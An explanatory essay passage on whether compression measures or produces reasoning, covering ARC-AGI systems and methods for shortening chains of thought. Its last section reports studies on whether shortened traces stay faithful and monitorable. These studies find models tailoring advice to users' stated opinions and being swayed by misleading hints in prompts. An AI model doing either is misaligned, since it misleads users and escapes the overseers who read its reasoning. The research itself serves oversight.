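| Tool that reverses text | Wikipedia text written backwards | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte |
| List of legal moves | Chess games | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move |
| Relevant documents | Answers to questions | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |
| Irrelevant documents | Answers to questions | 24.46 per answer | 21.52 per answer |
| 64 attempts at a summary instead of one | Short stories, preserving the meaning | 292.1 per story | 127.5 per story |

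The experiments are small, with 100 chess games and 100 questions, but on hard tasks the method can detect improvements that a success rate misses. For example, a component that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ saves 90 bits but has no visible effect on the success rate.

But only some of these savings come from reasoning. In the chess experiment, a program lists the legal moves and rescales the model's probabilities so that illegal moves get none. This doesn't change how the model ranks the legal moves, so the 3.3 bits saved come from the rules of chess. Relevant documents save bits largely because they contain the answer, which the model only has to look up. Only the story results show more computing time producing a shorter description, as the theories of Levin and of Achille and Soatto would predict. Even there, the gains diminished. Going from 1 attempt to 8 saved about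 117 bits, and going from 8 to 64 saved about 48 more.

### A billion bytes of Wikipedia

People have held text compression contests for two decades, partly in the belief that they measure intelligence. Matt Mahoney, who argued that compression is equivalent to general intelligence, runs the Large Text Compression Benchmark. It ranks programs by the combined size of the decompressor and the compressed version of a billion-byte Wikipedia file. The Hutter Prize, named after the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, also rewards lossless compression of Wikipedia.

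*tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes the program that took second place on Mahoney's benchmark in September 2026. The program compressed the benchmark file to 105.39 million bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte, using a transformer with 163 million parameters. The package contains a smaller starting network that takes up 4.33 million bytes. The program uses prequential coding for the rest, so it never has to send the final weights.

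Much stronger reasoners would lose badly under these rules because the weights count, as they did in Greene's experiment. The weights of even the smallest Qwen3 model would take up nearly six times tufazip's total. Larger Qwen3 models solve most of the problems in MATH-500, but entrants in the contest don't have to solve any. "Better compressor" therefore has no definite meaning unless we specify how much text there is and whether the weights count.

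Very good compression of one text probably does not require general reasoning either, because reasoning accounts for so few of the bits. In Sutskever's example of the murder mystery, a perfect compressor would need to work out who the murderer is. At tufazip's rate, a novel of 500,000 characters would take about 420,000 bits. If there are eight equally likely suspects, identifying the murderer saves 3 bits, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. Reasoning would help at other points in the novel too, but most of the bits encode the author's choice of words. A program could therefore win a compression contest without solving the murder, and two models with almost the same bits per character could differ greatly in how well they reason.

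### Separating cause from correlation

A controlled experiment could start with many copies of one partly trained base model, so that size, design and earlier training data are the same. The experimenters would randomly assign some copies to train further on text full of names, dates and other facts, and others to train on arguments and calculations whose endings follow from what comes before. They would use pilot runs to adjust the mixtures until these groups reached the same bits per character on a common sample of new text after the same number of training tokens. A control group would continue training on text chosen to leave its compression unchanged.

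Every copy would then go through the same short course of reinforcement learning, so that formatting did not decide the scores. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) shows that researchers can apply reinforcement learning to partly trained models. It also reports that base models that succeed more often over many attempts tend to do better after reinforcement learning. The experimenters should therefore test each copy before and after this training, with one attempt per problem and with many. The problems should be new, have checkable answers, and come from subjects that none of the mixtures covered.

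If better text compression itself improves reasoning, all the groups with better compression should beat the control group by about the same amount. If the copies trained on arguments do much better than those trained on facts, compression cannot explain the difference, because both have the same bits per character. The difference would instead depend on which regularities each model has learned.

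A further comparison would isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Half of the copies would train only for correct answers, and the other half would also be penalized whenever they compressed ordinary text better or worse than at the start. If the second half's reasoning improved as much as the first's, the improvement could not have come from better compression of text.

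## Do systems built to compress learn to reason?

Correlations between compression and benchmark scores don't show which causes the other. A more direct approach is to build a system explicitly to find short descriptions and then see whether it can reason.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Researchers have often tested such systems on ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a hidden rule is applied. In one puzzle, the rule shifts every object one cell to the right but leaves its bottom and right edges in place. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if the grid's size and every cell's colour are right.

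*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) explains why these puzzles are hard for machines. No two puzzles have the same rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance, and two to six examples are too few for ordinary training. The rules use only concepts that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each puzzle. People typically spend a little over two minutes on a puzzle.

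This makes the puzzles a good test of induction, because a solver cannot recall the rule and has to find it. They test deduction poorly, since the rule is usually easy to apply once found.

*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) gives the code lengths for one puzzle before and after a program finds the rule. These lengths follow the two-part formula of minimum description length (MDL).

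| | Bits for the model | Bits for the input grids | Bits for the output grids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 17.9 | 10,645.0 | 1,714.0 | 12,376.9 |
| Model with the rule | 127.4 | 1,711.3 | 0 | 1,838.7 |

The better model takes about 110 more bits to state and saves more than 10,000. The output grids need no bits because they follow from the inputs. These figures count every example ten times, which makes it easier for the bits saved on a handful of examples to exceed the bits needed to state a rule. If each example counted once, the rule would still shorten the total, from about 1,254 bits to about 299.

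### CompressARC

Liao and Gu (2025) applied the same principle with a neural network in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Their system, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters. It starts every puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, without the answer.

Ideally, one would find the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with anything at all in the missing grid. Such a program should fill the missing grid by the same rule as the others, because an exception would take extra bits. To make the search feasible, Liao and Gu consider only programs that work as follows:

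1. Draw a set of random numbers, z.
2. Feed z to the network, which gives each colour a probability in every cell of every grid.
3. Draw the colours from those probabilities.

The printed puzzle has to match the real one, so the program needs some bits to steer the choice of z and others to correct the colours. CompressARC therefore minimises

bits for z + surprisal of the known grids,

with more weight on the second term. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights and the distribution of z in whatever direction lowers the sum. The missing grid does not count towards the sum, so the network can fill it in freely. Training takes 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and the system's two guesses are roughly the answers that came up most often.

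In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and each outer box takes a colour that depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps the network's answer contained the dividing lines, and after 350 every box except the middle one had the right colour. By the end, 14 of the 18 parts of z carried no information. The other four encoded the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, much as a person might write down the rule. This is good evidence that compression can find the structure of a rule.

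CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the 400 evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark, and 34.75 per cent of the 400 easier training puzzles. A U-Net, a standard image-processing network, solved 0.75 per cent of the evaluation puzzles when Liao and Gu trained it on the same limited data. CompressARC had not been trained on any other puzzles, so it could not have memorised the answers.

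But CompressARC does not compress the puzzles in the strict sense, because the sum leaves out the network's weights. At one byte each, the weights would take about 608,000 bits, while eight grids of the largest size (30 by 30 cells, ten colours) take about 24,000 bits to list in full. Liao and Gu call this omission "somewhat reckless". In a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape, one part of z lost most of its information between steps 600 and 1,000 while the answer stayed the same. Liao and Gu think that information was by then stored in the weights, which would lower the sum without shortening the full description.

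The network's design limits this kind of cheating. It treats all colours alike, and it treats a rotated or reflected grid the same way as the original. To treat red differently from blue, the network normally has to get the difference from z, which uses bits. These built-in symmetries partly substitute for counting the weights.

The design also supplies many of the concepts. One kind of layer moves information across the grid in a straight line, and another shifts a pattern by one cell. Liao and Gu believe that CompressARC gets particular abilities from layers they designed to provide them. It can crop grids, fill in missing parts and join dots with lines, but it cannot count, rotate shapes or repeat an operation many times. They used the training puzzles to improve this design, so the system benefits from what they learned from those puzzles, even though its weights start untrained.

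### AlexNot

Case and Danger's system, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It looks for explicit programs that turn the input grids into the output grids:

1. It considers candidate programs that a person can read.
2. It scores each program by its error on the examples and its complexity. A program with low error and low complexity compresses the examples well.
3. It runs an evolutionary search, which makes variations on the better programs and scores those in turn.
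4. Built-in pattern detectors, based on concepts such as movement and counting, guide the search towards promising programs.

The result, as in Solomonoff's method, is a range of programs with approximate probabilities, not just the single best one.

AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 processor-seconds and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger also combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24.03 per cent, but that was on the contest's private puzzles, so the gain of 7.5 points is only a rough estimate of what AlexNot adds.

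A version called AlexNot-ODE rediscovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. Finding equations from measurements is closer to what Kepler did than solving grid puzzles is, and the result suggests that the method is not limited to such puzzles.

Case and Danger do not think compression is enough. As their title indicates, they explain understanding by compression, problem-solving by search, and intuition by pattern-matching. A score for error and complexity can only rank programs that the search has already proposed. In 30 seconds of computing, the search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, so its success depends heavily on whether the detectors guide it toward the right ones.

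### Short programs written by language models

*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) has language models compress data by writing short programs that reproduce it. These programs run without the model's weights, so the weights do not count towards the compressed size.

The test measures whether a model trained for other purposes can compress, which is the reverse of asking whether a system built to compress can reason. Recall can also help, since a model that recognises the digits of π can write a short program for them without having to discover the pattern itself.

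The most successful systems for ARC-AGI-2 also use language models to write programs, but not necessarily the shortest ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model write programs for a puzzle and test them separately. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices, with no single decisive component. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent.

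| System | Knowledge or data it uses | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Purpose-built layers; the target puzzle | 20% | |
| Brute-force search through rules (2024) | No training data | 40% | |
| Vakde's small transformer | About a thousand puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | Text from the internet | 87.5% | |
| AlexNot | Pattern detectors | | 13.33% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Pattern detectors and a trained network | | 31.53% |
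| Frieder's system | A language model with 176 billion parameters | | 87.22% |
| Chen's system | Winner of the 2026 contest | | 91.25% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But the large differences show that systems with an explicit description-length objective are far behind the best systems. Brute-force search through rules also scored twice as high as CompressARC on ARC-AGI-1, although on a private set of puzzles. So looking for short descriptions is not the only way to solve these puzzles, or the most effective so far.

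A defender can reasonably reply that Frieder's language model had already compressed an enormous amount of text during training and could use that knowledge to write plausible programs, whereas CompressARC had to start from scratch on every puzzle. This fits Achille and Soatto's theory that experience makes solutions faster to find by shortening their descriptions. But it also means that the gap between 13 and 91 per cent cannot show how good the objective is, because the systems started with such different amounts of knowledge.

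The small transformer offers a somewhat closer comparison. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one network from scratch on the examples from all the puzzles together, with the evaluation answers hidden. Each puzzle also had its own small set of learned numbers to distinguish it from the rest. Liao and Gu had proposed sharing weights between puzzles in a similar way, so that the program would contain common structure only once, but had not tested it. Vakde's score of 44 per cent fits the idea that sharing helps, but the two systems also differ in design and training data, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

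### Whether training finds the short solutions

The puzzles make it hard to tell whether a system has learned a rule in full or only well enough to solve one grid. Formal languages, sets of strings defined by exact rules, allow a stricter test. In the language aⁿbⁿ, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network that has only memorised short strings will fail on longer ones, so testing it on longer strings shows whether it has learned to count.

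In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained networks to minimise their complexity together with their errors. The networks learned aⁿbⁿ, several harder languages and addition. They were small enough for Lan and colleagues to work out how they operated and to prove that some of them are correct for every possible input, which no benchmark score could establish.

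*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the method failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested brackets of two kinds, because of limits in the search.

The same paper describes an experiment from *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) that comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective. The experiment used LSTMs, a type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. With the right weights, the LSTM could have solved aⁿbⁿ perfectly. Developers often try to keep networks simple by penalizing the absolute size of the weights (L1) or their squares (L2), but LSTMs trained with either penalty failed to learn the correct rule. Of the objectives tested, only description length had its minimum at the perfect solution.

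The size of a weight is a poor measure of its complexity. An L2 penalty is thousands of times larger for a weight of 64 than for a weight of 0.7312, although 64 is easier to write down. Description length measures the information needed to specify a weight, so a solution that requires large but simple weights can still have a short description.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, extended the theory to transformers. Their difficulty was the old one of choosing a code for hypotheses, in this case for a network's weights. They proved that there are codes for which the shortest total description approaches

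min [K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X, f)]

as the network's size and working memory increase. Here X stands for the inputs, Y for the correct outputs, and f for a function that gives each possible output a probability. The formula is the usual two-part sum, with the Kolmogorov complexity of f as the cost of the hypothesis. No other two-part code can be shorter by more than a constant that does not depend on the data.

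The proof shows how to make a transformer run any program that fits within its time and memory limits. The program goes into extra tokens placed before the input, and the other weights act as an interpreter that runs it. Under the code, the length of the model's description then depends only on the length of the program. Since this code rules out all other settings of the weights, it would be useless for ordinary training. Shaw and colleagues therefore constructed another objective suited to gradient descent and proved the same guarantee for it.

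The constant in these guarantees may be large compared with any real data set, as it is for Kolmogorov complexity. The guarantees also concern the lowest value of the objective, which training may never reach. To test whether training gets there, Shaw and colleagues built a transformer by hand that solved an algorithmic task with simple weights. Their objective favoured this solution, which also worked well on new inputs. But standard training methods failed to find solutions of this kind when starting from random weights.

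For this task, the theory was right about which solution is best, but ordinary training did not reach it. Shaw and colleagues also note that methods for compressing networks have not yet led to penalties that reliably improve performance on new data.

### Separating the objective, the search and the concepts

The objective determines which solution counts as best among those that fit the examples. The experiments on LSTMs and the hand-built transformer support judging solutions by description length, because in both cases a solution that generalised well also had a short description.

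Finding that solution is a separate problem. In some repeats of the coloured-box puzzle, one of the four useful parts of z lost all its information, and CompressARC usually failed to recover the answer. For about one evaluation puzzle in seven, it produced the correct grid during training but ranked it below its top two guesses. It solved 20 per cent of the puzzles with two guesses, but would have solved 33.75 per cent with 1,000. These ranking errors do not show that the objective was wrong, because the ranking depended mainly on how often an answer appeared rather than on its description length.

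A system's starting concepts determine which rules are short and which ones it can find quickly. CompressARC's inability to count, for example, comes more from its layers than from the principle of compression.

CompressARC's large lead over the U-Net does not show how much the objective contributes, because the two systems also have different networks. A better comparison would keep CompressARC's network, starting weights and number of training steps, and remove only the penalty on the bits in z. If the score fell from 20 per cent to nearly zero, the objective would account for most of CompressARC's performance, but if it hardly changed, most of the performance would come from the symmetries and purpose-built layers.

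For systems like AlexNot, researchers could remove search from the comparison by collecting, for each puzzle, many programs that fit all the examples but give different answers for the new grid, including at least one correct program. They would then compare how often the shortest program is correct with how often a randomly chosen one is. Repeating this in a language with the same number of basic operations, but chosen without regard to human concepts, would test whether brevity helps by itself. If the shortest program were usually right in the original language but no better than a random choice in the second, the advantage would come from the concepts that made the right rules short.

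## What a chain of thought adds, and what is lost when it is shortened

A reasoning model working on a problem spends most of its time writing text. To multiply 4,812 by 377, it may write out three partial products and add them up before it answers 1,814,124. This chain of thought, or trace, looks more like an expansion of the question than a compressed description of the answer, because it is much longer than the answer and every line follows from the two numbers and the rules of multiplication. It may also serve as working space, like the paper used for long multiplication.

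The difference matters to developers who want shorter traces to save time and money. A model could safely leave out most of a trace that merely spells out what the question implies, but if the model uses the trace as working space, shortening it removes computation the model may need.

### The information bottleneck

Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, propose that an ideal trace contains as little as possible beyond what the model needs to reach the right answer. They start from the information bottleneck, a method from 1999 for writing useful summaries. Suppose someone has to summarise X in a message Z, and a reader who sees only Z has to predict Y. A good message says little about X in general but a lot about Y, so it minimises

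I(X;Z) − μ I(Y;Z).

Here I is Shannon's mutual information, the average number of bits saved across all possible cases, and μ is the weight given to better prediction. For a reasoning model, X is the prompt, Z is the trace and Y is the correct answer.

This formula doesn't suit transformers, because the reader sees more than the message. Attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on all earlier ones, gives the model access to the prompt while it writes the answer. The formula would still reward a trace for copying useful facts from the prompt, such as the numbers 4,812 and 377. Massoli and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which counts only what the trace adds for a reader who already has the prompt. It maximises

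I(Y;Z|X) − β I(X;Z),

where β sets the price of a longer or more informative trace.

Nobody can calculate either term directly for a language model, so training uses substitutes. For the first term, the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the second, a separate language model that never sees the prompt measures the surprisal of the trace. This second model, the prior, stays fixed during training. The reward for each attempt is then

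correctness − β × (total surprisal of the trace).

### What a surprising token costs

Suppose the prior gives the four tokens of a trace probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the trace has a total surprisal of 7 bits. A uniform prior over a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would give each token a probability of 2⁻¹⁷. Each would then have a surprisal of 17 bits, for a total of 68.

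Under the uniform prior, a trace of T tokens always takes 17T bits to encode, so the only way to reduce that number is to write fewer tokens. Massoli and colleagues use this argument to show that an ordinary length penalty is a special case of their method. Some developers instead penalise a model for missing a target length, which corresponds to a prior that favours traces close to that length.

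Massoli and colleagues argue that their penalty discourages redundant text, but the most redundant tokens are often the most predictable, and those are penalized least. After "Let me double-", the word "check" adds almost no penalty, while the result of a difficult calculation may add a large one because the prior gives it a low probability. *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an older way of shortening text that does the opposite, keeping the surprising tokens and deleting the predictable ones.

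Massoli and colleagues accept that their penalty can fall on tokens needed for a correct answer, and rely on the reward for correctness to keep those tokens. Even predictable passages usually contain a few surprising tokens, so dropping a needless check still saves bits. The shortened traces had a higher surprisal per token than the originals, which suggests that in training the models learned to cut predictable passages rather than rewrite everything in more predictable words.

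### Results for small reasoning models

Massoli and colleagues trained four reasoning models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, using priors of the same two sizes. The table gives average results for one of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B, on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Version of DeepScaleR-1.5B | Accuracy | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8% | 6,747 |
| Surprisal cost, smaller prior, low β | 46.3% | 5,101 |
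| Surprisal cost, smaller prior, high β | 45.7% | 4,814 |
| Surprisal cost, larger prior | 44.7% | 3,370 |
| Penalty for missing a target length | 39.7% | 2,334 |

At the low setting, accuracy rose by 1.5 points and traces became about 24 per cent shorter. With the larger prior, the model wrote half as much and did about as well as before. Two of the five sets contain only 30 problems each, so single results are noisy, but the low setting raised accuracy in 25 of 32 comparisons across all the models and tests.

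To test whether a surprisal cost works better than a plain length cost, Massoli and colleagues also trained DeepScaleR with an equal cost for every token. They compared versions with traces of similar length, about 5,100 tokens for the surprisal cost and 5,200 for the equal cost. On a slightly different group of tests, the surprisal version scored 49.9 per cent and the equal-cost version 46.0 per cent. However, that equal-cost version had the strongest penalty in their trials, just below the level at which training collapsed, so it may be a weak baseline.

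Another length-based method, LAPO-I, did nearly as well as the surprisal cost. On the three sets where both have results, LAPO-I was less accurate on two, by 1.3 and 2.1 points, and more accurate on the third, by 0.8 points. Its traces were shorter on all three. The experiments support shortening traces selectively, but they don't establish that surprisal is the best way to choose what to cut.

A trace can become shorter in different ways. In one example, the problem gives the sine of one acute angle in a right-angled triangle and asks for the sine of the other. The original model worked out the third side with Pythagoras's theorem and repeatedly rechecked its reasoning. The retrained model used the fact that the sine of one acute angle equals the cosine of the other, which is a shorter and better argument.

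The other problem asks for the sum of the digits of a two-digit number whose cube is 912,673. The original model calculated 98³, found it too large, and then multiplied out 97³, using 965 tokens. The retrained model used 210 tokens and stated that 97³ = 912,673 without showing any multiplication. Its answer, 16, is right, but the trace no longer shows how the model reached it.

### Why the exact information is zero

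The first term of the conditional formula, I(Y;Z|X), is supposed to measure what the trace adds about the correct answer. Its exact value is zero, because the model generates the trace from the prompt and some random choices, without access to the correct answer. A reader who had the prompt, knew how questions relate to answers and had unlimited computing time would learn nothing more about the answer from the trace.

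Massoli and colleagues assume in their appendix that every prompt has exactly one correct answer, as 4,812 × 377 does. This leads to the same result, because the prompt then leaves no uncertainty about Y for a trace to remove. If one applied the formula literally, only the cost term would remain, and the best trace would be empty.

Their derivation is consistent with this. They replace I(Y;Z|X) with a lower bound. When each prompt has one correct answer, the bound is the average logarithm of the probability that the model answers correctly after writing its trace. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the bound holds even though I(Y;Z|X) is zero. Training can raise the bound and produce a better model, but it cannot raise I(Y;Z|X).

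If Y stood for the model's own answer, the trace would carry information about Y beyond the prompt, because different traces lead the model to different answers. This is also the sense in which attention breaks the original formula. But a trace that leads firmly to a wrong answer would be just as informative about Y as one that leads to the right answer, so rewarding that information would also reward wrong answers.

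Training improves how useful the trace is to the particular model being trained. Suppose a model has a 1 in 16 chance of answering correctly straight away and a 1 in 2 chance after writing a trace. The correct answer's code length falls from 4 bits to 1, so the trace saves that model 3 bits. A model that can do the multiplication without writing out the steps would gain nothing from the same trace. The objective makes sense only for a reasoner with limited computing power, the kind of observer for which Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity.

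The argument applies only to traces that a model writes without outside help. If the model runs a web search halfway through, the results can contain facts that the prompt did not determine.

### Computation from intermediate steps

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces the next token. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, and the model can build on it. A trace of 1,000 tokens therefore allows a chain of dependent operations up to 1,000 times as long as the model could perform if it had to answer at once.

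For example, suppose a ball is under one of three cups and the prompt lists 1,000 swaps. The prompt determines where the ball ends up, but working that out takes many steps. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap can take one easy step at a time. These positions add no information for an ideal reader, but each one makes the next easier to find.

*ORION* (Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work from 2023 and 2024 by Feng, Merrill, Li and their colleagues that links chains of thought to a wider range of solvable problems and a greater effective depth. These results describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, so they don't show how a trained model uses its chain of thought.

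Experiments with filler tokens come closer to separating the effect of extra computation from the effect of what the text says. Filler is text with no bearing on the problem, such as a row of dots. According to *Thinking Without Words* (2026), Goyal and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding pause tokens can improve reasoning, and Pfau and colleagues argued the same year that filler can extend what a transformer can compute.

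Later work found similar gains in large models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested models that had received no reinforcement learning for chains of thought. One task was to recall two facts and add them. With 50 dots between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent. With 50 counting tokens, Kimi K2's rose from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent. Filler placed before the question did not help. This is consistent with the models using the extra positions to work on the question, because a token can draw only on what comes before it.

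Other results are mixed. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that smaller models tended to benefit from almost any filler, but that more than 64 padding tokens severely harmed most of the models tested. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that every kind of filler helped a large Qwen3 model count variables, but none helped with an arithmetic task. In four-digit multiplication, using Fibonacci numbers as filler helped slightly, but using the names of animals, fruits or colours cut accuracy to nearly zero. Filler can evidently change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to extra computation.

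Filler also never matched an ordinary chain of thought in that study. A likely reason is that the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out so far. They give the model more positions to compute in parallel, but it cannot use them to write down a result and feed it back in at the first layer.

Description length does not capture the computation that filler tokens allow. A row of 50 dots has a very short description, and a good prior would soon predict each dot almost perfectly, so the row would take few bits to encode. But it gives the model 50 extra positions to compute in. The surprisal of a trace therefore does not measure how much work the model does while writing it. Measuring that work requires counting time, as Achille and Soatto do.

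### How short a trace can get

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) tests 31 instructions for writing shorter chains of thought, such as using only numbers, leaving out spaces or writing in Chinese. It covers models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three sets of mathematics problems. On one set, GPT-4o scored 81 per cent with an average of 586 tokens when given the usual instruction to think step by step, and 79 per cent with an average of 189 tokens when told to ignore proper grammar. It scored 42 per cent when it gave only the final answer.

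Results for most of the instructions fell close to a single curve relating the length of the trace to accuracy, so style mattered much less than length. The pattern was weaker for less capable models and harder problems. Llama 3.3's accuracy, for example, dropped from 74 to 63 per cent when it used only numbers, although it still wrote 304 tokens.

Lee and colleagues explain the curve by giving each question a token complexity, the minimum number of tokens that a given model needs to answer it correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about 53 tokens for one question. Under 29 of the 31 instructions, the model answered that question correctly if it wrote more than that and incorrectly if it wrote less.

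Across the models and problem sets, such thresholds correctly classified about 90 to 97 per cent of the attempts. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because Lee and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the results, and some threshold will perfectly fit any question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong.

If the thresholds are real, they determine how many tokens a perfect method could save. Suppose a model needs 20, 50 and 200 tokens for three questions and cannot solve a fourth at any length. Its best possible score is 75 per cent, and reaching it takes an average of (20 + 50 + 200)/4 = 67.5 tokens per question. If it can use only 20 tokens per question on average, it should answer the first two and skip the others. By this calculation, GPT-4o could have reached its best score on GSM8K with 24 tokens per question instead of 266, and on the harder MATH-500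 with 172 instead of 635.

A model's thresholds cannot be known in advance, so nobody should expect to reach these limits. With a perfect answer checker, one can get closer by asking for an immediate answer first, and for a longer trace only if that answer is wrong. Token complexity also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same on GSM8K, but Haiku's average threshold was 42 tokens and Sonnet's was 18.

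During reinforcement learning, models often settle on a certain trace length without being instructed to. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (Gan, Hao and Liu, 2026) explains this with an analogy to training a network. It treats each reasoning step as a move towards a solution, with noise that shrinks as the trace gets longer. Too short a trace is like underfitting the data, and too long a trace is like overfitting it.

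Their mathematics depends on treating possible reasoning states as a continuous space, which they justify by noting that the number of ways to word a step grows exponentially with the number of tokens. But different wordings of a step are still the same step, so this growth doesn't show that distinct ideas lie close together. A simpler explanation may be enough. Longer traces allow more computation but also give errors more chances to occur and accumulate, so at some length another step does more harm than good.

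### Losses on hard problems

Training a model on finished traces with words deleted can do a lot of damage. Tang and colleagues built a program that picks out the important parts of a trace and keeps each formula whole. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the shortened traces so that users could choose the level of compression, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that were both short and correct.

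| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC2023 | Science and mathematics questions from MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.8% (873 tokens) | 64.2% (1,675) | 47.5% (2,092) | 74.1% (1,081) |
| Trained on shortened traces, target of one fifth | 80.2% (303) | 47.8% (481) | 17.5% (782) | 54.3% (458) |
| After reinforcement learning | 85.8% (210) | 64.8% (452) | 50.0% (675) | 67.1% (330) |

Before reinforcement learning, the model lost 7 points on GSM8K's school problems but 30 on AMC2023's contest problems. An earlier method, which often broke up formulas, did even worse, scoring 10 per cent on AMC2023. It is evidently difficult to tell, after a chain of thought has been written, which steps a hard problem needs.

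Reinforcement learning recovered the losses on both sets of contest problems with even shorter traces, probably because the model could search for its own short solutions instead of imitating traces that had already been shortened. But the original model had not received this training, so some of the recovery may come from improved mathematical ability rather than better compression. The model also remained 7 points below the original on MMLU, which covers material unlike the training problems.

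Tanmay and colleagues replaced English with a symbolic notation they call Mentalese, after the philosophical idea that people think in an inner language. A trace might begin "SET: w; EQ: abs(180 − 5.5 * w) = 110", and each step is one short operation. Training on these traces alone again substantially reduced performance. After reinforcement learning, the models used 4 to 16 times fewer tokens than the original model and kept 90 to 98 per cent of its accuracy.

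In *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) look for phrases that recur across many reasoning traces with different names and numbers, such as "Leo has 17 pencils left". They shorten each pattern once and reuse the shortened version wherever the pattern occurs. Preparing training data this way takes far fewer resources than rewriting every trace separately, with a median accuracy loss of 1.21 points. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the loss was 1.2 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on MATH-500 and 4.3 on a test of logical inference.

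We would expect these losses if traces provide working space. Easy problems leave much of that space unused, so shortening their traces does little harm. The success of reinforcement learning shows that the original traces also contained a lot of waste, even on contest problems.

### Whether people can still check shortened traces

People also read traces to find out how a model reached its answer and whether something improper influenced it. A short trace can lead to the right answer but be useless for this purpose.

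Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this with three reasoning models and three methods for shortening their traces. One method cut traces off at a fixed limit, another set a target length in the prompt, and the third rewarded traces for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

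They measured faithfulness by how well a trace helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. The readers were other language models. Each saw the model's answer about one person, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and predicted its answer about a similar person, first without the trace and then with it. The score is

(accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

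If the trace raises the reader's accuracy from 60 to 72 per cent, the score is 12/40, or 30 per cent.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained versions. When Olmo3-7B's traces were about 70 per cent shorter, its score fell from 38 per cent to around 21 per cent. But one version of Qwen3-8B wrote 65 per cent less, and its score rose from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent.

Most of the decline came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. The original Olmo3-7B's answers on diabetes cases depended almost entirely on glucose level, and its traces gave glucose as the main factor. The traces of a version trained to write less still did so, but its answers no longer followed glucose level reliably. When asked the same question repeatedly, the original gave its most common answer 99.4 per cent of the time and the retrained version 83.5 per cent. The faithfulness score for this task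 fell from 76.7 to 11.8, and rewording the traces could not have made up for such inconsistent answers.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, which is whether a reader of the trace can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer. In one test the prompt revealed the user's opinions, and the models sometimes adjusted their advice to match. A reader could still detect this in traces up to 70 per cent shorter, often because the traces began by summarising the user's views.

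In another test, a sentence in a medical question pointed towards a wrong answer, for example by stating that most colleagues preferred it. Most of the shortened traces were only slightly less revealing than the originals. But with the shortest length target, monitorability, scored from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.2 in all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3-4B.

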